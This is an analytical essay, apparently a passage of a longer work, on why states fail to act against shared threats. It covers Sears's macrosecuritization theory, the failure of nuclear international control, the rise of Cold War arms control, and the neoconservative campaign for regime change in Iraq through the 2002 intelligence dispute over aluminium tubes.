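The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why states so rarely act against dangers to everyone in the dissertation he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract. Sears called this failure to act a failure of macrosecuritization, which means treating something as a security threat to all of humanity. No world government exists to speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders may see a technology as a threat to everybody and favor joint restraint, or they may see a rival who has it as a threat to the nation and try to get it first. Sears argues that macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear the rival more than the technology.

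He names three conditions that determine which story prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much power domestic groups have over the state and what they want from it, and what leaders believe about threats. He compares the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the convention against biological weapons between 1968 and 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

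All three conditions were unfavourable in 1946. The war had just destroyed the old balance of power. The scientists had public attention, but General Groves and his allies in Congress had more influence over the government. Truman's letter about the gun is what the theory predicts of a leader who has accepted the national story. But the two stories were less separate than the theory suggests. Franck's group argued for international control largely because American cities would be exposed without it. They used the national story to argue for the other story's conclusion, and this failed too.

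Realists think the choice of story made no difference. They argue two states that had just become each other's main rival could not hand over the most powerful weapon in existence, because neither could be sure the other would keep its word, and the one that was cheated might not survive. The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that even without particular hostility between states, new technologies create a severe collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain from cooperating but each has reason not to. States do not yet know what the technology will do, and some are much better placed than others to exploit it. Both conditions held in 1946, when only one country had the bomb.

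The Soviet evidence supports the realists. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin set up an all-out programme to build the bomb, and he seems never to have seriously considered giving it up. Soviet spies had already supplied much of the American design. The plan would have put international managers in Soviet mines and factories, exposing a badly damaged country to its main rival, and changing the veto clause would not have altered that. Better advocacy in Washington therefore probably could not have produced an agreement on anything like these terms.

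Advocacy may still explain what the United States offered. Truman's officials argued for months about the offer, and those who won were more suspicious of Moscow than Stimson or Lilienthal. If the government had followed Stimson, it would have made a different offer, which Stalin might have found harder to refuse in public. Realists also treat mistrust as fixed, but wartime secrecy had helped to cause it, as Bohr predicted. Nobody made the offer Stimson wanted, so this argument was never tested.

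The biological weapons case does not clearly separate the two explanations. Washington and Moscow agreed to ban a whole class of weapons in 1972 even though they were still rivals and mistrusted each other. But the convention had no inspections, and biological weapons were of doubtful military use to states with hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union then built a huge secret programme, which supports the realist view that such promises cannot be relied on. Sears also counts the distribution of power among his causes, so his theory and the realists' often predict the same thing. With three cases, one of them unfinished, his method can show that his explanation is plausible but not that theirs is wrong.

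A different objection is that making humanity's survival a goal of security policy might globalise power rather than safeguard humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise this question in the subtitle of *Existential security*, though they credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with risks to humanity's survival. Gromyko objected to Baruch's plan on much the same grounds, because the proposed authority would have acted in humanity's name while the United States and its friends held most of the votes.

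### How the bomb became hard to give up

The initial failure of international control does not explain why governments never returned to it after everyone had seen what a hydrogen bomb could do. According to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears's work, two features of nuclear weapons explain why states built them and still have them.

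One reason international control failed was that people disagreed in 1945 about whether the bomb threatened humanity's existence and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians believed both, but Truman was only half persuaded. Scholars of technology call this kind of problem the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change course easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to agree that they should. By the time they know, they have built armies, alliances and careers around it. The disagreement in 1946 was reasonable given the evidence, since the United States had only a handful of bombs, each far weaker than the weapons of the 1950s.

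The other feature is that nuclear weapons seem to do some good. Many people believe that they make major wars rarer, though a war would be much worse if deterrence ever failed. The benefit is immediate, while the harm would probably come later. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, to take an illustrative figure, it would be about 63 percent over a century but less than 8 percent over a president's two terms. Each president can sensibly leave the problem to the next, and so can each generation. Rendall (2022) makes the same case in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* and calls deterrence a "front-loaded good". He adds that the American and Russian publics think nuclear war surprisingly likely, but most people do not name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because they expect it in the distant future and think they can do nothing about it.

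Other scholars see the states themselves as the obstacle. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, compare nuclear weapons with climate change and conclude that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as permanent. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, suggests that states need a stable identity, and that nuclear powers resist disarming partly because the weapons have become part of theirs.

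Lock-in has been far from complete. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory soon afterwards. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. These reductions became politically possible once the Cold War ended, which suggests that rivalry had kept the numbers up at least as much as habit had. But no great power has given up all its nuclear weapons. The argument about early benefits and later drawbacks explains this better than rivalry alone, because the great powers kept their weapons even in the 1990s, when relations between them were friendly.

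### The invention of arms control

By the mid-1950s many American experts had stopped looking for a way to get rid of the bomb and begun to ask how two hostile states could live with it. The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that these experts formed an epistemic community that played a key role in creating both the idea and the practice of nuclear arms control. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody could learn from experience how one might start. Leaders had to rely on theories and models, which gave the people who made them unusual influence.

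The community consisted of several groups with some common ground, including economists and mathematicians at RAND, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, and physicists at MIT and Harvard who had worked in the wartime laboratories. At RAND, the logician Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases. Schelling, then at Harvard, generalised the problem. If both sides' weapons are vulnerable, each has a reason to strike first in a crisis and knows that the other does too, so war could start even if neither government wanted it. Deterrence is stable only if both sides can absorb an attack and still retaliate.

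It follows that a country can be safer when its enemy's weapons are safe from attack, and less safe when it defends its own cities. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a defence that can shoot down 100. The defence is nearly useless against an attack by all 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's missiles, the defence can stop the remaining 100. The defence can therefore make striking first more attractive, which gives the enemy a reason to attack earlier or build more missiles. Adler notes that many generals found such theories "odd" because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

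Some members reached the same conclusion by trying to make defence work. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, had been staff director of a government study of civil and military defence in 1957. It convinced him that no defensive effort could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war if the Soviet Union was ready to match that effort. Others came from the earlier campaign. Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck report, proposed partial force reductions years before they became fashionable. He never worked at RAND or held office, but his ideas reached people who did.

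In 1960 the experts met for a summer study near Boston and published their ideas in a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They had a programme ready when Kennedy won the election that November. Wiesner became his science adviser, economists from RAND went to work for McNamara at the Pentagon, and in September 1961 Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

Even in office, they did not always win. The United States built more than 1,000 long-range land-based missiles in the 1960s. In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech explaining why missile defences would feed the arms race. In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a small missile defence system, supposedly against China, because Congress and the Joint Chiefs had been pressing for one.

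### Persuading the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union was already building a missile defence around Moscow, and its leaders saw nothing wrong with that. When McNamara explained the danger of such defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin answered, as McNamara remembered it, that defence was moral and offence immoral. American scientists had been making McNamara's argument to Soviet colleagues for years, at Pugwash conferences and in a smaller private group. According to an account that Adler cites, Western experts at a 1958 Geneva conference on preventing surprise attacks had often said that they expected to convince the other side by logical argument.

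Some Soviet scientists did come to agree. A month after Glassboro, Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of an American proposal to limit missile defences. Talks began in Helsinki in November 1969, and on 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a later protocol cut the number of sites to one. In the preamble, the two governments stated the experts' theory almost word for word, calling limits on defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

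Adler argues that American experts worked out the theory of arms control, their government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. He presents this as evidence against structural realism, the view that the distribution of power among states explains how they behave.

Realists reply that the treaty came when the two sides had become equal. In the early 1960s the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union and no reason to accept limits, while the Soviet Union would not agree to remain inferior. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States, and both could gain from stopping. This explanation also covers 1946, when only one side had the bomb. The treaty's end supports it too, because the United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker but the theory of stable deterrence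 was the same as thirty years before.

Parity explains the timing well, but not why the two governments put their strictest limits on defences, which most people would regard as less threatening than offensive missiles. Equal powers could as easily have limited the missiles and left defences alone. Instead, the agreement on offensive missiles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed the same day was temporary and loose, and both countries multiplied their warheads in the 1970s by putting several on each missile.

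A realist can still explain that choice without the experts. Missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that the United States would use its technology to win a race to build them. Nixon had reason to trade his system away, since it had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only on the vice president's casting vote. But advocates were partly responsible for the opposition to the system. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, both physicists who had advised the government, attacked missile defence in *Scientific American* in 1968, and people in the suburbs of several cities protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby.

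Adler's claim is strongest as an account of what the treaty contained. In Kingdon's terms, parity opened a policy window, and the experts had a proposal ready. How far the experts changed Soviet minds is less certain. Kosygin's answer shows that somebody had to persuade Moscow, but Soviet leaders had good reasons to sign even if they never accepted the theory. American leaders also used arms control for purposes that had little to do with stability, such as calming the dispute over Germany and slowing the spread of nuclear technology to newly independent states.

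### What the experts did not ask for

The historian Benjamin Wilson (2025), in *Strange stability*, denies that these experts restrained the arms race. Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) quotes him as saying that they "wore a progressive face" while they protected existing arrangements and closed off more radical change. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* summarises his evidence about money, which is that the scientists who advised the government and warned the public also developed weapons for companies and federal projects. According to Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, Wilson argues that they followed a doctrine of "development without deployment", which let them oppose putting a missile defence into service while still being paid to research it.

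A financial interest does not show that the experts' reasoning was wrong, or that they did not believe it. Wiesner concluded that defence was hopeless, which was unlikely to help business. The experts also cannot have defeated international control, because it had failed before most of them entered the debate. Wilson's stronger argument is that their theory undermined the idea of disarmament. If stability depends on being able to retaliate, very small arsenals look dangerous. A state that hides 20 bombs gains almost nothing when its rival has 1,000, but a decisive advantage when its rival has none. Officials who disliked disarmament for other reasons could now reject it on the grounds that it would endanger peace.

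Adler's account, though sympathetic, confirms that there was a choice. Scientists who favoured disarmament agreed to support arms control "as a temporary measure", and the peace movement helped to make room for it. Arms control treaties were in force, with some gaps, for more than fifty years, until New START expired. The Point's *AUKUS, alliances and a world sliding back toward nuclear brinkmanship* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia are now legally free to deploy as many nuclear weapons as they want.

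## How did regime change in Iraq become American policy?

Some determined critics in Washington thought the Soviet Union would use the arms control agreements of 1972 to overtake the United States. In the 1990s some of these critics, and younger people they had taught or employed, campaigned for the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. Several of them held high office when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. They left many letters, drafts and reports that show clearly what they wanted, but it is much harder to find documents showing that anyone in power acted because of them.

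### The neoconservatives and Team B

According to Dusanic and Penev, most histories trace neoconservatism to left-wing American thinkers who moved right in the mid-twentieth century in reaction to Stalinism. They formed a loose group that communicated mainly through magazines such as *Commentary* and tended to drift apart until a common enemy brought them together.

By the 1990s the best-known neoconservatives included Paul Wolfowitz, a Pentagon official who had studied under Albert Wohlstetter, and the writers William Kristol and Robert Kagan. The historian Joseph Stieb's *The Regime Change Consensus* quotes Kagan and Kristol describing themselves as "conservative internationalists", committed to American leadership and to spreading democracy and free markets. They wanted a "benevolent global hegemony", in which the United States would stay stronger than any rival and use its strength to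 promote these principles. They thought regimes that were brutal at home also endangered their neighbours, so spreading democracy would make Americans safer too. The policy scholars Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay call the neoconservatives "democratic imperialists", and contrast them with "assertive nationalists" such as Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, who also wanted military supremacy but had little interest in rebuilding other countries.

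Some of these people had challenged an official view of a threat before. In 1976 critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, complained that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts, known as Team B, study the CIA's secret evidence and write competing estimates. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet intentions, and Wolfowitz was one of its advisers. The panel argued that the CIA counted Soviet weapons carefully but wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It believed that those leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

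They had some reason to distrust the CIA, which had underestimated Soviet missile building in the 1960s. But they also treated missing evidence as a sign of danger. They found no proof that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might already have deployed a system that could. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had.

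Their conclusions reached the press in December 1976. By then Pipes and another adviser to the panel, Paul Nitze, belonged to the new Committee on the Present Danger, which later campaigned against SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but it is hard to say how much the committee contributed, because Carter himself asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The members gained more influence in 1981, when Reagan, who had belonged to the committee, gave dozens of them posts in his administration.

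### An unfinished war

In February 1991, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded six months earlier. President George H. W. Bush ended the ground war after 100 hours and left Saddam in power. Stieb explains the decision in Wild Blue Yonder's *Dr. Joseph Stieb on "Lead up to the Second Iraq War"*, an Air Force podcast interview. Officials expected that a march on Baghdad would leave the United States indefinitely occupying a divided country it did not understand. They also thought it would wreck the coalition and exceed what the UN and Congress had approved, and they doubted that outsiders could turn Iraq into a democracy.

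Bush had publicly urged Iraqis to push Saddam aside. But when Shia and Kurdish Iraqis rebelled in March, American forces did not help them, and Saddam crushed the rebellions. Regime change was what Stieb calls a "vague hope" in Washington, not a policy. Some officials thought a general might remove Saddam for them.

After the 1991 Gulf War, American policy was to contain Iraq. The United States and its partners imposed economic sanctions, sent inspectors to destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, kept Iraqi aircraft out of parts of the country and occasionally bombed military targets. Dick Cheney, who was defence secretary during the war, defended the decision to stop short of Baghdad.

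### The 1992 guidance

Cheney's department was also working out the purpose of American forces after the Soviet Union collapsed. It would set out its answer in the Defense Planning Guidance, classified instructions that tell the armed forces what to prepare and budget for. *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (National Security Archive, 2008) uses declassified drafts to reconstruct how officials wrote it. Lewis "Scooter" Libby, who worked under Wolfowitz, directed the drafting, and Zalmay Khalilzad of Libby's office has received most of the credit for the version of 18 February 1992.

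MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992) reprints parts of that version. The first objective was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" as threatening as the Soviet Union had been. To do this, the United States had to keep any hostile power from dominating a region, such as Western Europe or southwest Asia, whose resources could support a bid for global power. It also had to be ready to act alone when allies could not agree.

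Someone leaked the draft to *The New York Times*, which reported it on 8 March. White House and State Department officials called it "dumb", and Senator Joseph Biden criticised its "Pax Americana" thinking. Libby and his colleagues then replaced "rival" with "hostile power" and made similar changes elsewhere, but kept most of the ideas. Cheney published a version in January 1993, in his last weeks as defence secretary. According to Militarist Monitor's *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance*, Khalilzad later told the journalist James Mann that Cheney had praised him for having "discovered a new rationale for our role in the world".

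The drafts are good evidence of influence within the Pentagon, because Cheney supervised the work and issued the result, but they are weak evidence of a plan to overthrow Saddam. The word "preempt" does not appear in the released text, though the National Security Archive suspects that some censored passages discuss preventive action against weapons programmes. Neoconservatives were also not alone in wanting military superiority, and the Archive notes that this aim could be traced back to the 1940s. Bill Clinton's election in 1992 removed the drafters from power before they could do much with their strategy.

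### The letters of 1998

In 1997 Kristol and Kagan founded the Project for the New American Century, a small conservative institute in Washington. The Clinton Library holds its correspondence with the White House in the collection *Project for a New American Century (PNAC)*. In the institute's best-known document, the *Letter to President Clinton on Iraq* (26 January 1998), eighteen people urged Clinton to make Saddam's removal the aim of American policy.

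The signers argued mainly from uncertainty about Iraq's weapons. Iraq was obstructing the UN inspectors, and America's partners were losing interest in enforcing sanctions. Even with full inspections, the signers thought, it would be "difficult if not impossible" to monitor chemical and biological weapons production. They expected that the United States would soon be unable to tell whether Iraq had such weapons, and that this uncertainty would by itself destabilise the Middle East. Team B had reasoned in much the same way about the Soviet navy. If uncertainty itself was the danger, inspectors could do little to make Iraq look safer, because they could never learn enough to remove it.

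The signers called for a willingness to take military action in the near term and for Saddam's removal in the long term, but they did not ask for an invasion. They warned of the danger to American troops, to Israel and friendly Arab states, and to the world's oil supply. They did not mention terrorism or democracy, both of which later became central to the case for war.

Clinton did not adopt the proposal, so the letter shows only that eighteen well-connected people held this opinion in early 1998, and therefore did not get it from the September 11 attacks. Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz, Richard Armitage, John Bolton and Robert Zoellick all signed and later held prominent posts under George W. Bush. Bush and Cheney did not sign, nor did Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, or Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser. The appointments can be explained without the letter, since most of the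 signers had already served in Republican administrations.

On 19 February Richard Perle, the Reagan official behind the zero option, and Stephen Solarz, a former Democratic congressman, published another open letter to Clinton. According to Informed Comment (2004), they called for a "comprehensive political and military strategy for bringing down Saddam and his regime" and named an Iraqi exile group, the Iraqi National Congress. Clinton was not persuaded, so in May the Project for the New American Century (1998) wrote instead to the Republican leaders of the House and Senate, since Congress could pass a law.

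Later writers sometimes gave the institute too much credit. Two scholars claimed that it developed and sold the war almost single-handedly. Militarist Monitor's *Project for the New American Century*, which cites them, calls this an exaggeration but still describes the group as the most effective advocate of neoconservative ideas in those years. An institute of that size could not have won over Congress unless many other people had already given up on containment.

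### Why containment lost its defenders

In the dissertation behind his book, Stieb (2019) asks why containment lost so much support even though it had largely succeeded. By the end of the 1990s, the Iraqi army was far weaker than in 1990, UN inspectors had destroyed most of the forbidden weapons, and Iraq backed down when the United States threatened retaliation. Yet containment had few public defenders left in Washington. Members of Congress, journalists and experts had come to agree that only removing the regime would solve the problem. Stieb calls this the "regime change consensus".

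Containment had serious problems. Saddam survived several attempts to overthrow him, so the policy might have to last for decades. Smuggling protected his family and officials from the sanctions, which hurt ordinary Iraqis instead. Other countries wanted to trade with Iraq again. A reasonable person could conclude from this either that containment was failing or that it needed repair. Stieb argues that most of the people who made and debated American policy chose between these conclusions based on their ideas about Saddam's regime.

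The most important of these ideas was that Iraq was totalitarian. In 1979 Jeane Kirkpatrick, later Reagan's ambassador to the UN, distinguished totalitarian governments from authoritarian ones. Totalitarian governments, she argued, seek to remake their societies completely and to expand abroad, while authoritarian ones mostly want to stay in power and may reform in time. She used the distinction to defend American alliances with right-wing dictators. During the 1980s, when Washington wanted a counterweight to revolutionary Iran, American officials treated Saddam as a dictator they could work with. After he invaded Kuwait, advocates of regime change classed him as totalitarian.

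This made the milder policies look useless. Sanctions could not work through public discontent, because Saddam allowed no independent groups that could turn discontent into pressure. Inspectors could not find weapons in a police state determined to hide them. Even a coup would leave the ruling Baath party and its ideology in place. Supporters of containment could answer complaints that the policy was working badly by proposing better sanctions or stricter inspections, but those proposals did not answer people who believed containment could never work against this kind of regime.

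Iraqi exiles gave authority to the argument for regime change. Kanan Makiya, who wrote *Republic of Fear*, described Baathism as an Arab form of fascism and argued for removing the regime on human rights grounds. Ahmed Chalabi, a mathematician with a doctorate from the University of Chicago, led the Iraqi National Congress. The exiles told Americans that Iraqis would welcome democracy, which helped advocates answer the charge that the United States simply wanted to dominate the region.

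By the mid-1990s the CIA had told its officers not to accept intelligence from Chalabi, and the State Department distrusted him too. But many neoconservatives and other conservatives admired him, and Stieb thinks liberals were especially fond of the exiles. Chalabi's popularity is evidence that American politicians wanted to hear what he told them. It is weaker evidence that he changed their minds, because most of them already disliked Saddam and had been warned about Chalabi's reliability by people whose job was to judge it.

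Neoconservatives led the coalition against containment, according to Stieb, but Democrats and liberal intellectuals also took part. Left-wing and religious activists who opposed sanctions helped weaken containment too, although many of them wanted relief for Iraqi civilians and did not want a war. The Clinton administration's language about Saddam, which sometimes invoked Hitler, made a cautious policy sound tough and protected Clinton from criticism at home, but it also made it harder to explain why the United States should leave Saddam in power.

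Stieb's evidence is about politicians, officials and writers, and mostly shows what they agreed to say. They agreed much less about what to do. Before September 2001, few of them called for an invasion, and some hoped Iraqi rebels could do the fighting.

### The Iraq Liberation Act

The *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* turned this agreement into a declared national aim. In it, Congress declared that the United States should seek to remove Saddam's regime and promote a democratic government in its place, and authorised about $97 million in aid for opposition groups. The U.S. House of Representatives (1998) passed the bill on 5 October by 360 votes to 38, with 36 members not voting. The Senate passed it two days later by a unanimous voice vote.

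The act expressly did not authorise the use of American forces beyond supplying aid and training, so the members who voted for it were not voting for an American war. One senator said that Congress was "empowering Iraqis to liberate their own country". SourceWatch's *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* reproduces remarks in which Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, compared the plan with American support for anti-communist rebels during the Cold War. The act was easy to vote for because it allowed members to condemn a hated dictator without risking American lives or much money.

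Clinton signed the act on 31 October but distanced himself from it. In *Statement on Signing the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998*, Clinton (1998) described the commitment to the opposition as "the sense of the Congress". He added that sanctions and UN disarmament efforts would continue, and that the opposition would get only the support it could use effectively. In 2000 Chalabi complained at a congressional hearing that American officials were disparaging his group.

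On the day Clinton signed, Iraq halted all UN weapons inspections, according to a chronology from the Institute for Palestine Studies, *Saturday, October 31, 1998* (1998). The inspectors left in December, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. There were no UN weapons inspectors in Iraq for the next four years, which led to the uncertainty that the letter's signers had predicted.

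The act is the best documentary evidence from before September 2001 that the campaign had changed something. In January the signers had asked the president to make Saddam's removal an American aim, and in October he signed a law that did so. But the crisis over inspections was also pushing Congress in that direction, and nobody can separate its effect from the letters' effect. The act also had little effect on what the government did about Saddam until there was a president with other reasons to use it.

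### Nine months and nine days

When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, he appointed many of the campaigners. Stieb cites the scholar Gary Dorrien's count of twenty neoconservatives in top positions at Rumsfeld's Pentagon or on Cheney's staff. These appointments were not enough to change the policy. Bush had campaigned against "nation-building", and in his first months his government made no serious move to overthrow Saddam. Powell tried to repair the sanctions by narrowing them to military goods.

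In the institute's defence report of September 2000, Kristol and his colleagues argued that American forces must be able to win several large wars at the same time, according to *Benevolent Global Hegemony*, an essay on Kristol. They also wrote that the armed forces would modernise slowly without a catastrophe "like a new Pearl Harbor". This passage concerns military technology and does not prove that the writers wanted the September 11 attacks or knew about them beforehand, though some readers later took it as a sign that they did.

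On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda, a terrorist network based in Afghanistan, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. According to an aide's notes, Rumsfeld wanted to know that afternoon whether the available information was good enough to strike Saddam as well as al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. When Bush met his advisers at Camp David on 15 September, Wolfowitz argued for attacking Iraq, and Powell objected that other countries would not support it. Two days later Bush chose to deal with Afghanistan first, but he told the Pentagon to plan for Iraq as well. The same day, Wolfowitz wrote to Rumsfeld that even a 10 percent chance of Iraqi involvement in the attacks would make eliminating the threat from Saddam a top priority.

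The Project for the New American Century published another open letter on 20 September, urging Bush to remove Saddam even if no evidence connected Iraq with the attacks. Militarist Monitor's *The Rise and Decline of the Neoconservatives* emphasises that this was "a mere nine days" after the attacks. The letter shows how quickly people outside the government had an argument ready, but it cannot have put Iraq on the agenda, because officials had raised the subject in private meetings more than a week earlier. Nor did Bush follow the signers' advice at once. The records of those meetings are much stronger evidence of influence, since they show officials pressing their case on a president who had yet to decide.

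Bush asked Rumsfeld about the state of the war plans for Iraq on 21 November. Stieb thinks that in late 2001 or early 2002 Bush accepted the argument for treating Iraq as part of the same threat. Historians have found no record of a single decisive meeting, so they have to infer from later actions when he made up his mind, and they disagree.

### A doctrine of prevention

In September 2002 Bush published a National Security Strategy that made the new thinking official policy. International lawyers had long accepted, with some dispute, that a state may strike first against an enemy that is about to attack, which they call preemption. Preventive war is fought against an enemy that might become dangerous later. Bush's officials used the word "preemptive", but their policy was one of preventive war. They wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to hostile states and terrorists seeking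 weapons of mass destruction, and they claimed the right to act even when they did not know when or where an attack would come.

The strategy also aimed to dissuade other countries from building forces equal to America's, which closely resembles the first objective of the 1992 draft. Mann argues that the earlier guidance supplied the rationale for Bush's policies. Some of the same people were also back in office. But the published parts of the 1992 draft contain no doctrine of preventive war. And because the United States was still far stronger than any other country, officials could have reached the same aim without consulting the draft.

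In Lauterbach's constructivist account, American strategy had rested on a norm of keeping the peace through deterrence together with allies, but after September 11 the administration thought this norm had failed. Neoconservatives acted as norm entrepreneurs for a new one, under which the United States could police the world through preventive war, alone if necessary. This account explains well why officials thought the old rules no longer applied. But the replacement is better described as one administration's doctrine than as a norm, because a norm has to be shared, and many governments, including close allies such as France and Germany, rejected this one in 2002 and 2003.

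### From al-Qaeda to Iraq

The September 11 attacks explain why Americans were ready for war, but not why the war should be against Iraq, which had not carried them out. In *The Road to Baghdad* (2006), the political scientist Andrew Flibbert argues that officials and writers used an interpretation of the world they already held to connect the attacks to a war with Iraq.

The government could have treated the September 11 attacks as the crime of a single network and limited its response to that network. Wolfowitz, Libby and Douglas Feith, another senior Pentagon official, instead placed the attacks in a larger story about tyranny and American power. In that story the danger was the "nexus" of terrorists, hostile states and weapons of mass destruction, because a hostile state might give such weapons to terrorists who could not be deterred. Iraq fitted this story because people had spent ten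 years describing it as a fanatical regime that nobody could contain. Flibbert calls these advocates policy entrepreneurs, and they fit Kingdon's use of the term, with September 11 as their policy window.

Supporters of regime change had to explain why Saddam, who had always seemed to care about his own survival, would give his most valuable weapons to a group that might bring American retaliation on him. The writer Laurie Mylroie had offered an answer before the September 11 attacks in *Study of Revenge*, where she argued that Iraqi intelligence was behind the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and that Saddam wanted revenge on the United States more than he wanted safety. Terrorism experts considered the book conspiratorial, but Wolfowitz praised it. Stieb doubts that Mylroie influenced public opinion much and thinks she mattered because she influenced a few important people. In 2002, officials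 publicly used intelligence to support the claim that Iraq was connected to terrorists.

The nexus argument also united people who wanted different things. Wolfowitz said in May 2003 that weapons of mass destruction were "the one issue that everyone could agree on". Neoconservatives could hope for a democratic Iraq, and assertive nationalists could hope for a display of American strength, but both could accept a war to keep such weapons from terrorists.

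Flibbert's account fits the early debates fairly well. The officials who first raised Iraq had called for Saddam's removal in 1998, while Powell and Rice seemed sceptical of the focus on Iraq.

The evidence is weaker on how the idea reached the president. Tunc, in *What Was It All About After All?*, points out that Cheney and Rice, whose opinions Bush valued, began to champion military action against Iraq only after September 11. Wolfowitz and his colleagues may have persuaded them, but Cheney and Rice had also just lived through the attacks and feared another, so they could have changed their views on Iraq on their own. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, said Bush asked him on 12 September to find out whether Saddam was responsible. That was three days before Wolfowitz made his case at Camp David, although Bush had been hearing about Saddam for a decade and did not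 need Wolfowitz to suggest the name.

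## How was the case for war made in 2002 and 2003, and why did its critics fail?

Regardless of when Bush decided on war with Iraq, he wanted the support of Congress and the public. His government began its public campaign in late August 2002, when Cheney told a veterans' convention that many officials expected Saddam to acquire nuclear weapons "fairly soon". In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) counts four main claims in the months that followed: that Saddam would attack Americans almost regardless of the risk to himself, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to getting a nuclear weapon, and that he already had chemical and biological weapons. Almost none of this turned out to be true.

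### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the available evidence supports. Officials who prepare for the worst are not necessarily inflating a threat, because evidence about an enemy is usually ambiguous and caution is part of their job. Kaufmann therefore looks for four signs, any one of which would be enough. Officials may make claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible, or accept alarming reports on weaker evidence than reassuring ones. They may assume the worst on several largely unrelated questions, although honest analysts would sometimes err in the other direction. Or they may argue in a circle, as Bush's officials did when they treated Saddam's hostility as evidence that he had forbidden weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

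Democracies are supposed to catch such mistakes. Voters pay for wars, so they have reason to demand good arguments, and the press, independent experts and the opposition have reason to expose bad ones. Kaufmann thinks this "marketplace of ideas" failed in 2002 partly because the government changed the question. For years Americans had debated whether they could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought they could. The government asked instead whether Saddam would attack the United States. Some people who had been content to contain Iraq could support a war to protect American cities, so the majority that had favoured containment split. Kaufmann compares this with the 1850s, when the new Republican Party broke up a stable Democratic majority by making slavery the main issue in American politics.

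The president also had advantages his critics lacked. He controlled the secret intelligence and could release the parts that helped him. His office carried more authority on national security than any newspaper or professor, so journalists reported his claims even after experts had discredited them. The opposition was afraid of looking weak. And after September 11, people were more willing to believe that another enemy might strike and less critical of anyone who promised to prevent it.

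Kaufmann probably overstates how far the government had to shift opinion. He describes a settled consensus for containment, whereas Stieb found that most politicians and commentators had given up on it by the end of the 1990s. They had not called for an invasion, so the government still had to persuade them to support one, but the belief that Saddam had to go was already widespread.

### The aluminium tubes

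The claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme depended mainly on its attempts to buy aluminium tubes. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, reconstructed the dispute over the tubes in 2005. According to its *Case Study*, American intelligence agencies had seen no firm evidence by the end of 2000 that Iraq had restarted the programme. In March 2001 they learned that it was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong alloy, and they obtained samples from an intercepted shipment.

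The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the kind needed for a bomb. The Army's experts on conventional weapons encouraged this view by advising that the tubes would make poor rockets. The Department of Energy, which knew more about centrifuges than any other part of the government, thought Iraq probably wanted them for rockets.

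The technical evidence suggested that the tubes were more likely meant for rockets than for centrifuges. In 1996 Iraq had told international inspectors about an 81-millimetre rocket made from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The Energy Department considered the tubes too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, and the department thought it very unlikely that any country would choose this method.

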